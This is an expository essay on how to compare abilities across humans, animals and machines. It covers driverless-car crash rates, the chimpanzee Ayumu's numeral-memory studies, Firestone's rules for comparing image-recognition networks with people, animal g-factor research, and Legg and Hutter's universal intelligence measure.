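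When highly automated vehicles rear-ended human-driven ones, a person was controlling the automated vehicle in 72% of the crashes. California also required companies to report crashes with any property damage, while the data on human drivers' crashes came from police records. Some of the differences between the two sets of crashes may therefore come from which crashes were reported.

Later evidence on turning looks much better for driverless cars. Jang used an AI model to sort written reports of driverless crashes into the categories that federal researchers use for crashes by human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the subset that was almost all Waymo crashes, the range was 0.09 to 0.32. If the total number of crashes was also 68% lower, as IIHS found, Waymo's rate of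 these turning crashes was at least 90% below the human rate. Waymo itself reports a similar reduction in crashes at intersections.

This does not directly refute the 2024 result, and Jang regards the two as not directly comparable. Jang's category includes crashes in which a person turns left into an oncoming taxi that is going straight, whereas Abdel-Aty and Ding looked at turns by the automated vehicle itself. The AI model that sorted the crashes also chose the right type only about 74% of the time overall, and the federal data provided no way to check its accuracy on turns across another vehicle's path. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely get into the dangerous crashes that turning vehicles cause, but weaker evidence on how well they make turns themselves.

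The later comparisons do not give an equivalent result for dawn and dusk. Waymo knows when its own cars drive, but the public data do not show how many miles people drive at each hour, so nobody can calculate a human crash rate for those periods to compare with Waymo's.

### When the mix of driving changes

If a driverless car did crash more often at dusk, its average crash rate would depend on how much it drove then. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles in daylight and 6 times at dusk, and a driverless car crashes once in daylight and 12 times at dusk. If $p$ is the share of miles driven at dusk, the human average is $4(1-p) + 6p$ and the driverless car's is $1(1-p) + 12p$.

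| Share of miles at dusk | Human average | Machine average | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.10 | 1.55 | 62% lower |
| 20% | 4.40 | 3.20 | 27% lower |
| 33⅓% | 4.67 | 4.67 | equal |
| 50% | 5.00 | 6.50 | 30% higher |

A company could truthfully report the results in the first row, then expand its evening service and get those in the last row without any change to the car. Using the separate rates for day and dusk, the company could also decide when to use human drivers. If 5% of miles were at dusk, using the machine by day and human drivers at dusk would give 1.25 crashes per million miles, fewer than using either alone.

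Real fleets change their mix of driving whenever they expand. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's vehicles travelled only on city roads that the company had already mapped. The cities in its data also get little snow. Waymo's average crash rate is therefore good evidence about similar driving, but not about driving on icy roads. To compare conditions, researchers would need every company's crashes and miles in each one. Federal rules require companies to report the crashes but not the miles.

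## Number memory in chimpanzees and image recognition in machines

A city can use crash rates to decide whether to allow driverless taxis without knowing how the cars make decisions. Researchers who compare minds usually want to infer an ability, such as memory or vision, from a score. Even a precise score can mislead them, because it also depends on practice, the senses and the answers that the test allows. One well-known result seemed to show that a chimpanzee had a better memory than university students, and others that image-recognition software works nothing like human vision.

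### Ayumu and the hidden numerals

Ayumu, a male chimpanzee, was born in 2000 at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. His mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to label numbers of objects with Arabic numerals. From 2004, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa trained three mothers and their young, including Ai and Ayumu, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order.

The researchers then made the task depend on memory in two ways, which Matsuzawa describes in *Primate Memory*. In the masking task, touching the lowest numeral covered the others with white squares, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. In the limited-hold task, white squares covered all the numerals after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, before the chimpanzee had touched any of them.

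Inoue and Matsuzawa published the results in 2007. Ayumu and a group of university students both got the whole sequence right about 80% of the time with five numerals and the longest exposure, according to Yong's *Chimps trump university students at memory task*. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move from one part of the screen to another, the students fell to about 40% and Ayumu stayed near 80%. Touching the five squares at random would be right once in 120 attempts, so the students also remembered a good deal. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that Ayumu had an eidetic or "photographic" memory, which keeps a detailed image of a scene after a brief glance.

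### The effect of practice

Unlike the students, Ayumu had practised the task. He did four sessions a day, five or six days a week, according to the blog cogsci.nl, which takes the figures from the study's supplementary data. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice on the same task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy.

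Cook and Wilson (2010), in *In Practice, Chimp Memory Study Flawed*, a letter to *Science*, called the unequal practice a basic methodological error and complained that the media had spread the claim uncritically. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, report that Cook and Wilson also trained two university students, who reached 90% against Ayumu's 80%. The original claim has persisted anyway. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrects a blog post from twelve years earlier that had declared the chimpanzees the winners.

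Four trained people are enough to refute the claim that humans cannot do what Ayumu did, but too few to show how an average trained person compares with an average trained chimpanzee. The chimpanzee sample was no better, because Ayumu was included for being good at the task. Matsuzawa writes that the other two young chimpanzees also did much better than the students, but Ai did no better than students who were new to the test. Elizabeth Brannon of Duke University, quoted in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, thought the results as a whole showed "a major qualitative similarity" between the species.

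Matsuzawa accepts that people improve with practice but maintains that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on the masking task with all nine numerals. Silberberg and Kearns tested five numerals, so their result doesn't contradict his claim. A fair test of it would need people willing to practise for as long as Ayumu did, which few adults have a reason to do.

### Is it a test of working memory?

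*Working memory* is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind while using them. Read and colleagues doubt that the numeral tasks measure it well, which is an objection to the tasks' construct validity.

In the masking task, the first numeral is still visible when the chimpanzee touches it, and the last is the only square left, so a sequence of five requires memory for only three positions. A chimpanzee that remembered two of them and guessed between the last two squares would be right half the time. In an earlier experiment, Ai was right in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%. A chimpanzee with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so Ai's score is consistent with memory for two positions, although the experimenters had claimed five.

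Ayumu deserves more credit by the same reasoning. In the limited-hold task, all five numerals disappear before the first touch, so a chimpanzee must remember four positions to answer correctly without guessing. One that remembered only the first two would be right one time in six, and one that remembered the first three, half the time. Ayumu was right 79% of the time, well above both rates.

Read and colleagues do not try to explain this score with a small working memory. They argue that a camera-like image, if Ayumu had one, would not be working memory. They also cite doubts about whether the white squares erased the afterimage that a bright display leaves in the eye. Matsuzawa reports that a noise outside once distracted Ayumu for ten seconds after the numerals had vanished, and he still touched the squares in the right order, which counts against an afterimage. This happened only once,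 but an experimenter could easily repeat it by adding delays of different lengths.

Other memory tests rank the species differently. Read and colleagues describe one in which people and chimpanzees used a joystick to turn over cards on a screen and find matching pairs. With abstract dot patterns, chimpanzees did slightly better than chance on two or three pairs and no better than chance on four. People beat chance by a wider margin as the number of pairs increased. From this and other evidence, Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for adult humans.

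A test with boxes produced a more favourable result for chimpanzees. Each box contained food, and the chimpanzee had to open them one at a time without returning to an empty one. The score was the number of boxes opened before the first mistake. The best chimpanzees remembered at least four items, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, and the researchers compared them with seven-year-old children. Read and colleagues object that this compared the most successful chimpanzees with average children. They estimated what the other chimpanzees would have scored with six boxes, the number the children had. The last column of the table gives the average of those estimates and the scores of the chimpanzees that reached six boxes.

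| Version of the test | Seven-year-olds | Chimpanzees that reached six boxes | All nine chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different-looking boxes, shuffled after each choice | 4.0 | 5.7 (one animal) | 3.6 |
| Different-looking boxes, left in place | 5.3 | 5.6 (six animals) | 5.5 |

The objection holds for the shuffled boxes, where the apparent lead came from a single chimpanzee, Kofi. When the boxes stayed in place, the chimpanzees still did as well as the children, although Read and colleagues warn that their method overestimates the missing scores.

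These results make it hard to say which species has the better memory. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, the pattern behind the g factor. But a chimpanzee's success with numerals does not necessarily mean it will do well on tests with cards or boxes.

### Speed with numerals up to 19

In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) report a newer comparison in which the chimpanzees were faster than people. They spent more than three and a half years teaching the same six chimpanzees to order numerals up to 19, then compared the four that had mastered the range with six human adults. Four numerals, such as 6, 8, 12 and 15, stayed visible until the chimpanzee or person touched them, so the task tested how quickly each species could order numerals without relying on memory.

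The chimpanzees took about 700 milliseconds on average to make the first touch, while the human adults took about 1,000 and slowed down as the number of two-digit numerals increased. Every chimpanzee was faster than every person. Ayumu's time hardly changed, at 594 to 672 milliseconds, however many two-digit numerals were on the screen. All four chimpanzees were perfectly accurate with single-digit numerals. With two-digit numerals, most of them made mistakes, while people's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

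Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest that chimpanzees favour quick answers and people favour correct ones. They acknowledge that years of daily practice on the device may also have made the chimpanzees faster. The instructions also matter, because the experimenters asked the people only to touch the numerals in ascending order and did not mention speed, whereas the chimpanzees earned food for each correct trial. One person took about five to six seconds per trial and made no mistakes, which was a sensible way to follow that instruction, but the researchers left this person out of the human average.

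This study has the same weakness as the one from 2007. It measured a real difference in speed between practised chimpanzees and unpractised people, but nobody can tell how much of that difference is due to species rather than practice.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between *competence* and *performance* in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with a native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed." The speaker knows the right form, so the slip is a failure of performance. Someone who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks competence.

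Better tests can reveal a competence that is not apparent in ordinary behaviour. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed infants one object resting on a surface and another floating in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating one, as if it had surprised them.

A better test can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn the grammar is much better evidence of a difference in linguistic ability than the failure of chimpanzees raised around English speakers to speak.

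The 2007 numeral study drew a conclusion about competence from a comparison of performance. The students' score of 40% accurately measured their untrained performance but greatly underestimated what people could learn to do.

### Three rules for fairer comparisons

Firestone applies the distinction to programs that recognise images. Most of his examples are convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures to detect simple patterns and combine them into more complex ones. By 2020 these networks were close to human accuracy on some tests but made mistakes that no person would, such as classifying an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough. Firestone draws three rules from experiments that looked for less obvious explanations of such differences between people and machines.

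The first rule is to put human-like limits on machines. A network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. A standard screen shows 256 levels of each colour, so a change smaller than one level may never appear on it. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a network misclassify it badly. This may partly reflect the difference in input, though some took it as proof of "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines."

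Elsayed and colleagues passed pictures through a model of the human retina before several networks classified them, and looked for changes to the pictures that would still fool the networks. The networks now classified a cat as a dog only when the changes added features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture very briefly also classified it as a dog. Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from the eye, though Firestone doesn't expect this to explain every such case.

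Firestone's second rule is to put machine-like limits on people. A network trained on the ImageNet collection has to choose from a fixed set of labels, so it cannot label an image "black and white bars on a swirling background". Such networks had assigned familiar labels, such as "crossword puzzle", with high confidence to patterns that looked meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose between the network's label and one or more labels picked at random. People chose the network's label more often than chance.

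This experiment makes the machine's answers look less bizarre, but "more often than chance" is a weak standard. With two labels, chance is 50%, so 60% agreement over enough trials would meet it. The people also chose from only a few labels, while the networks chose from hundreds. The result shows that people can see some resemblance between the pattern and the label, but not that they would have chosen that label from the full list.

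The third rule is to use tests suited to each kind of system. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, such as the cockpit and wheel of an aeroplane, but that their accuracy drops from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the patch shrinks below a critical size. The accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same patches, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues repeated the experiment with patches selected by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks evidently rely on different parts of a picture, but both can depend on a few crucial details.

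### A difference that remained

Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching or whether one was inside the other, but they remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one of these same-or-different problems, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

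Firestone checks this result against each of his rules. Giving the machines human-like limits would not close the gap, since people were already doing better. People and machines chose between the same two answers. Nothing about the drawings obviously favoured people, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can learn similar tasks. He concludes that the difference is probably deep, as it was with Nim and sign language, but allows that another test might overturn this conclusion.

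All these experiments are from 2020 or earlier, and Firestone limits his conclusion about same and different to the kind of network that Kim and colleagues tested, so it is not evidence about the models of 2026. Many of those models can describe a picture in their own words, so a fixed list of labels no longer explains their mistakes. Firestone's first and third rules still matter for them. A model that receives a shrunken copy of a photograph may miss a detail because shrinking removed it, and test pictures that people selected may still suit people better than models.

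### Equal conditions or adapted ones

Firestone's first two rules make conditions more equal, and the third makes them deliberately different. Each approach has a cost.

Testing two species under the same conditions can put one at a disadvantage. Ayumu and the students saw the same numerals for the same 210 milliseconds, but only Ayumu was familiar with the task. Giving both the same hours of practice would still not make them fully equal, because the students had used numerals since childhood, while a chimpanzee has to learn them from scratch. As an extreme example, Firestone points out that psychologists who study rewards would learn little by paying both rats and human adults in dollars.

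When conditions are adapted so that people and networks see different patches, ranking them by percentage correct no longer makes sense, because one set of patches may be easier. Researchers can still compare the pattern of results, such as whether accuracy drops suddenly or gradually. They can use this comparison to test a theory about how recognition works, but not to decide which system is better at it.

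Adapting the test also lets a researcher who believes that a machine or an animal has some ability blame every failure on the test and propose another. Firestone proposes treating machines as psychologists treat infants and chimpanzees, so that researchers who claim a deep difference must first rule out the likely superficial ones. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle when researchers should stop adapting the test. Blaming the test is more convincing when the explanation predicts something new. For example, the idea that babies have poor control of their hands predicted that they would succeed on a test that only required looking.

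Many networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they relied on texture more than shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with misleading textures, and these networks then classified such pictures by shape. Firestone takes this as evidence that the networks could have used shape all along but didn't need to. But training on new pictures changes a network, so the result is better evidence of what such networks can learn than of what the original networks could do. Likewise, the people who matched Ayumu after practice showed what they could learn to do, not what they could do on the first day.

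### When only performance matters

Someone choosing a system may see no reason to care about competence. If a car's vision software mistakes an overturned bus for a snowplough, it doesn't help the passengers to know that the software might have done better with other labels. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program needs to know how many tumours each would miss on its own scans. It would be absurd to blur the program's images to imitate the human eye, because sharper vision is one reason to buy it. Firestone does not dispute this, and separates the engineering goal of building capable machines from the scientific goal of comparing them with minds.

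The practical view is right when the test closely resembles the job, but it is less helpful when the job will change. The reason for a failure also affects how hard it is to fix. New training pictures were enough to make networks rely on shape, whereas Kim and colleagues thought that convolutional networks would need a fundamentally different design to learn "same" and "different" efficiently. Two programs with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in how easily they can be improved, and a buyer who looked only at the scores would not know which to choose.

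## The search for a general ability factor in animals

A score on one test, such as remembering numerals, shows little about what else an animal can do. Psychologists therefore give many tests to the same individuals and check whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. Among people, they usually do, and the *g factor* is a statistical summary of that tendency. For about twenty years, researchers have looked for a similar factor in mice, monkeys, birds and dogs. A g factor only describes differences between members of one group, so finding one would not provide a single scale for ranking all animals and machines.

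### From test scores to a factor

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and finds the correlations below. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither score helps to predict the other.

| | Memory | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vocabulary | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
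| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Puzzles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

All the correlations between different tests are positive, though none is strong. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the four scores that accounts for the most variation between people. This total is called the first component, and here it accounts for 40% of the variation. A test's correlation with the total is its *loading*, which ranges here from about 0.55 for memory to 0.7 for arithmetic. Researchers usually take a first component as a sign of a g factor if every test has a positive loading and the share of variation is large.

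The share depends on the number of tests as well as the correlations. If every pair of $k$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first component captures

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

of the variation. Four tests with correlations of 0.2 give 40%, but four completely unrelated tests would still give 25%, and three would give 33%. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variation that the tests have in common, and would credit a general factor with about 20% in this example. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, argue that it suits the search for g better, although many animal studies use principal components.

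*General cognitive performance declines with female age* (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single factor captures about 40% of the variation in humans. Full IQ tests typically have 11 to 17 parts. With 15 parts, a 40% share requires an average correlation between parts of about 0.36, so the human result is much stronger than the same percentage from four tests.

### Evidence from mice, monkeys and birds

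The best-known animal work is on laboratory mice. The psychologist Louis Matzel and colleagues tested them on five tasks covering different kinds of learning. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that scores on all the tasks were positively correlated, and that the first factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation in several experiments. Mice that did well also tended to have better working memory.

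Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons aged 1 to 18 on four touchscreen tasks. The birds had to learn which pictures went together, remember a colour for up to eight seconds, peck a lit target quickly, and adapt when the rewarded colour changed. The analysis of all four tasks produced two components of similar size, and neither had positive loadings on every measure. When the researchers excluded the reaction-time task, every loading on the first component was positive, and that component captured 44% to 45% of the variation. They had reason to exclude the task, because it may have measured how fast a bird moves rather than how fast it decides. But two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and the picture task had a loading of only 0.16 to 0.25, so the component mostly reflects the memory task and the task in which the rewarded colour changed.

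Soravia and colleagues tested 38 wild southern pied babblers, birds that live in groups in the Kalahari. The babblers learned which of two lids hid a mealworm, learned the opposite rule the next day, and had to go round a transparent barrier instead of pecking at it. One factor accounted for 59.5% of the variation in performance across the three tasks.

The next table gives the estimated average correlation between tests, which makes these results more comparable. The pigeon figure comes from the published correlations, and the others come from the formula above, which slightly overstates the average when correlations are unequal.

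| Group | Measures | Share of first factor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical IQ test | 15 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Pied babblers | 3 | 59.5% | 0.39 |
| Laboratory mice | 5 | 38–43% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 44–45% | 0.22 |

The babblers' share is much larger than the human share, but their average correlation is about the same. The shares for mice and pigeons match the human share, but their correlations are weaker.

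The broadest of these batteries was for cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 of them on 11 tasks, such as reaching round a barrier for cereal, grabbing a swinging raisin and telling numbers apart. The tasks' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. Squaring a task's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor explains, which was between 6% and 29%, and about 13% on average.

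All 11 loadings were positive, but they could not have been negative, because the method calculates each one as the square root of a share of variation. A simulation provides better evidence of a general factor. The tamarins' general scores correctly predicted which of two monkeys did better on a task in 64.5% of comparisons, excluding ties. Random scores analysed in a similar way did better than that only about 2% of the time. The tamarins probably have a weak general factor.

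Song sparrows did not fit the pattern. Their scores produced two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest this may be because the sparrows' scores were inconsistent from year to year.

### How strong is the pattern?

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between cognitive tasks from earlier studies. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. At that correlation, scores on one task account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Yet if every pair of five tasks had a correlation of 0.185, the first principal component would account for 35% of the variation, which looks close to the human figure.

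Small samples make individual studies hard to interpret. With 22 animals, the correlation between two unrelated tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.22, larger than the average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found. *Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of corvids (the crow family), reports that one component explains 93.4% of the variation in five tasks, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between tasks. An unusual sample or set of tasks is a more likely explanation than these birds being far more consistent than people.

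The choice of tasks can also decide whether a factor appears. Van Horik and colleagues reared 200 pheasant chicks and analysed the 31 that completed every trial of nine tasks. Only four of the 36 correlations between tasks were significant, and one of those was negative. A factor extracted from all nine tasks was no stronger than chance could produce. The researchers then tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 gave a significant factor, which explained 29% to 36% of the variation.

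All 14 sets contained the same three tasks: pecking through paper to reach a worm, catching a worm attached to a moving clock hand, and adapting when the rewarded colour changed from green to blue. Only 20 of the 84 sets contained all three. A researcher would probably have found a general factor in these birds if they happened to include all three tasks, but not if they left any out.

### Repeating almost the same test

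The pheasants were inconsistent even when two tasks differed only in colour. They learned that green meant food and blue did not, and later did the same with yellow and pink. Their learning speeds on the two versions had a correlation of −0.07. When the rewarded colours were switched, the correlation between the two versions was 0.13. A score that does not predict performance on nearly the same task is a poor measure of any ability, general or specific.

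Some animal scores are much more repeatable. The pigeons had to adapt to five successive changes of the rewarded colour, and their scores on the last three changes correlated with one another at 0.60 to 0.74. But scores on the first two changes predicted none of the later ones, so the task apparently measured something different once the birds were used to it. Practice also affects comparisons between species, as in the number-memory tests of the chimpanzee Ayumu.

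A factor may also come from a single learning process that every task requires. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) analysed only the four colour tasks, using data from the 111 pheasants that had completed them. All four tasks depend on *associative learning*, here the linking of a colour with food. One factor explained 36% of the variation, and the researchers called it *a*, for associative learning, instead of *g*. Many animal test batteries, including the one for babblers, rely heavily on such tasks. A factor that explains about 40% of the variation is therefore not enough to show that an ability extends beyond learning what leads to food.

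### The case for a general factor

Researchers who think that animals have a general factor can argue that noisy tests hide it. Random error lowers the correlation between two tests. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities, where reliability is a test's correlation with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37, about the same as for human tests. Banerjee and colleagues suspected that noise partly explained the tamarins' low loadings. The argument is good in principle, but it requires researchers to measure reliability, and many have not. Tests noisy enough to hide a general factor would also be a poor guide to an individual animal's ability.

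Another reply is that specific abilities do not rule out a general one. Human abilities seem to form a hierarchy, with g above narrower factors such as memory and speed. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, point out that earlier studies of dogs extracted several factors without checking whether they were related. Most also used a technique that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which can hide a general factor.

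The objection about associative learning is weaker if g itself comes from one process. Some psychologists think human g reflects many processes that different tests share, while others think one weak ability, such as attention, can limit all the others. On the second view, finding a single process behind an animal's scores might explain g rather than refute it, provided that process affects more than one kind of task.

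The strongest evidence for a general factor would be that it predicts something outside the tests, as human g predicts jobs, health and length of life. Soravia and colleagues cite earlier work on wild Australian magpies in which birds with higher general scores reproduced more successfully. In their own babblers, birds with lower general scores raised more fledglings each year. They suggest a trade-off, since energy that goes into the brain is not available for breeding. Age may also contribute, because older females had lower scores and tended to produce more young. The babbler result is still some evidence that the scores measure something real, since pure noise would not predict breeding in either direction, but it counts against the assumption that a higher score is always better for the animal.

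In African striped mice, specific abilities predicted survival, but a general score did not. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice and recorded how long they survived from the start of the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems and at holding back an unhelpful response survived longer. Surviving males were also better at adapting when the exit from a box changed sides. The sample is larger than in most of the bird studies, and the results suggest that combining scores can discard information that predicts survival.

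### Differences within a species and between species

Even a strong and reliable factor would not provide a scale for comparing species, because it does not measure how well a species performs overall. If every pigeon had needed ten more sessions to learn the picture pairs, they would all be slower learners, but the correlations, the loadings and the share of variation would be the same. These depend only on how each bird differs from the group average.

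General scores are standardized within each species, so the average is zero for both pigeons and tamarins. A pigeon with a score of +1 is one standard deviation above the average of the pigeons in the study, and a tamarin with +1 is one standard deviation above the average tamarin. Equal scores therefore don't show that the two animals have equal ability.

An ability that every member of a species has contributes almost nothing to the species' g factor. Nearly all people learn a language in childhood, so this ability explains little of the variation in human test scores, even though language is one of the largest differences between people and pigeons. Test designers strengthen this effect when they leave out questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because those questions cannot separate individuals.

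In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues call g "populational" because it is a feature of a sample rather than of any one individual. They add that ability scores estimated from one population are not properly comparable with those from another, even if both took the same tests. This problem is worse for machines, which have no natural population. Someone has to choose which machines to include, and that choice affects the factor, as in factor analyses of AI models.

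Animal researchers use a capital *G* for a factor that describes differences between species. Mixing these with differences between individuals of the same species can create a factor where neither species has one. Suppose two tests are unrelated within each of two species, but one species averages two standard deviations higher on both. If a researcher pools equal numbers of each species, the tests will have a correlation of 0.5. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* therefore describes separate calculations for both species together and for each species alone. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, raised concerns about how researchers use *g* and *G* and about ranking species by cognitive ability.

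### Ranking the primates

To compare species, researchers need results from different species on the same tasks. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, collected such results for 24 genera of primates (groups of closely related species). The data came from 30 procedures of nine kinds, such as getting food off a bent wire, using tools and remembering where food was hidden. They ranked the genera within each procedure and fitted a statistical model in which the performance of genus $i$ in procedure $j$ is

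$$Z_{ij} = \theta_i + \eta_{i,g(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the general ability of the genus, $\eta_{i,g(j)}$ is any special strength or weakness in that kind of task, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. A genus that was excellent with tools but poor at everything else would have a large $\eta$ for tool use. Deaner and colleagues found no significant effects of this kind. General ability alone gave the right order in 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera, or 85%. Great apes did significantly better than every other group.

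This is much better evidence for comparing species than a factor found within one species, but the 85% is partly a result of the method, because the model was predicting the same rankings that the researchers had used to estimate the abilities. It is also higher than the tamarins' 64.5% partly because averaging several animals in a genus removes some of the noise. Banerjee and colleagues took the difference as a sign that primate groups vary more in general ability than tamarins do, but only on the assumption that the two studies were similarly noisy.

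The ranking depends on several other assumptions. Deaner and colleagues chose primates partly because most rely on vision and can use their hands, so the same tests would suit them. All the tests involved vision and none was social. The researchers also left out kinds of task on which they had found no differences between species, so the results cannot show how often primate species perform equally well. The weight of each ability depends on which experiments earlier researchers happened to publish. Some of those experiments were very small. One memory study included only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla.

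Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, argue that many apparent differences between animals come from the test situation. A likely example in the primate data is a procedure in which macaques beat all three great apes. It presented the objects inside plexiglass bins, which later work found highly distracting for some species. Deaner and colleagues argue, persuasively for most of their results, that one distraction is unlikely to favour the same animals across many different tests. They also argue that eyesight cannot explain most of the differences, since macaques see about as well as great apes but did worse in most procedures. They leave open whether the ranking holds only for visual problems, because nobody had run comparable tests using smell or another sense.

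A high general ability could also be a set of separate abilities that evolved together in the same animals. Deaner and colleagues proposed checking whether the same individuals within a species do well on every task, as the tamarin study later tried to do. They call the idea of ranking species on a single scale "flawed" and do not claim to have found such a ranking.

Less closely related animals are harder to rank. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes work by Juliane Bräuer and Natalie Uomini on chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows. Each species is highly sophisticated in one area but does poorly in others that researchers had generally believed were linked to it. Any ranking of the three would depend on how much weight each area is given.

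### Measuring generality in one individual

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a way to measure generality without comparing an individual with a population. They plot the proportion of tasks that it solves, $\psi(h)$, against their difficulty, $h$. *Capability* is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh.$$

*Generality* is high when an individual solves almost everything up to some level of difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. A child who could do every kind of simple household job would have high generality but low capability. On 25 problems that required continuing a series of letters, one person had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program.

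The method separates two ideas that "general intelligence" usually combines, but it needs a scale of difficulty that suits everyone being compared. Difficulty can be defined by how many others fail a task, but this makes the measure depend on a population again. It can also be defined by a property of the task, such as the length of the delay in a memory test. In one of the primate experiments, the delays ran up to three minutes, and longer ones were harder. A computer can store the location of the food for years, so the length of the delay would hardly affect its score.

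## The universal intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter

Nobody has found a list of tasks, or a scale of difficulty, that suits both a macaque and a computer. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula that gives a single number to any agent, whether a fly, a person or a program. It is probably the most explicit general measure yet proposed for both natural and artificial systems. But nobody can calculate the number exactly, and it depends on a choice of weights that the formula leaves open.

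### How the measure works

An *agent* is anything that receives information and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it interacts with, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a *reward*, a number indicating how well it is doing, and then acts. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments, so the same set-up can represent chess, a maze or a written exam. Legg and Hutter chose rewards, much as dog trainers use treats, because they could not assume that every agent understands instructions.

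In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased towards heads, a good player will notice after a while and start guessing two.

The agent's expected total reward in an environment $\mu$ is written $V(\pi,\mu)$, where $\pi$ is the agent. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so $V$ always lies between 0 and 1. The *universal intelligence* of the agent is

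$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu),$$

where the sum covers all computable environments of this kind. $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction. A random string of the same length almost always has no description much shorter than itself. The length of a program also depends on the language, so the formula needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer with its own programming language.

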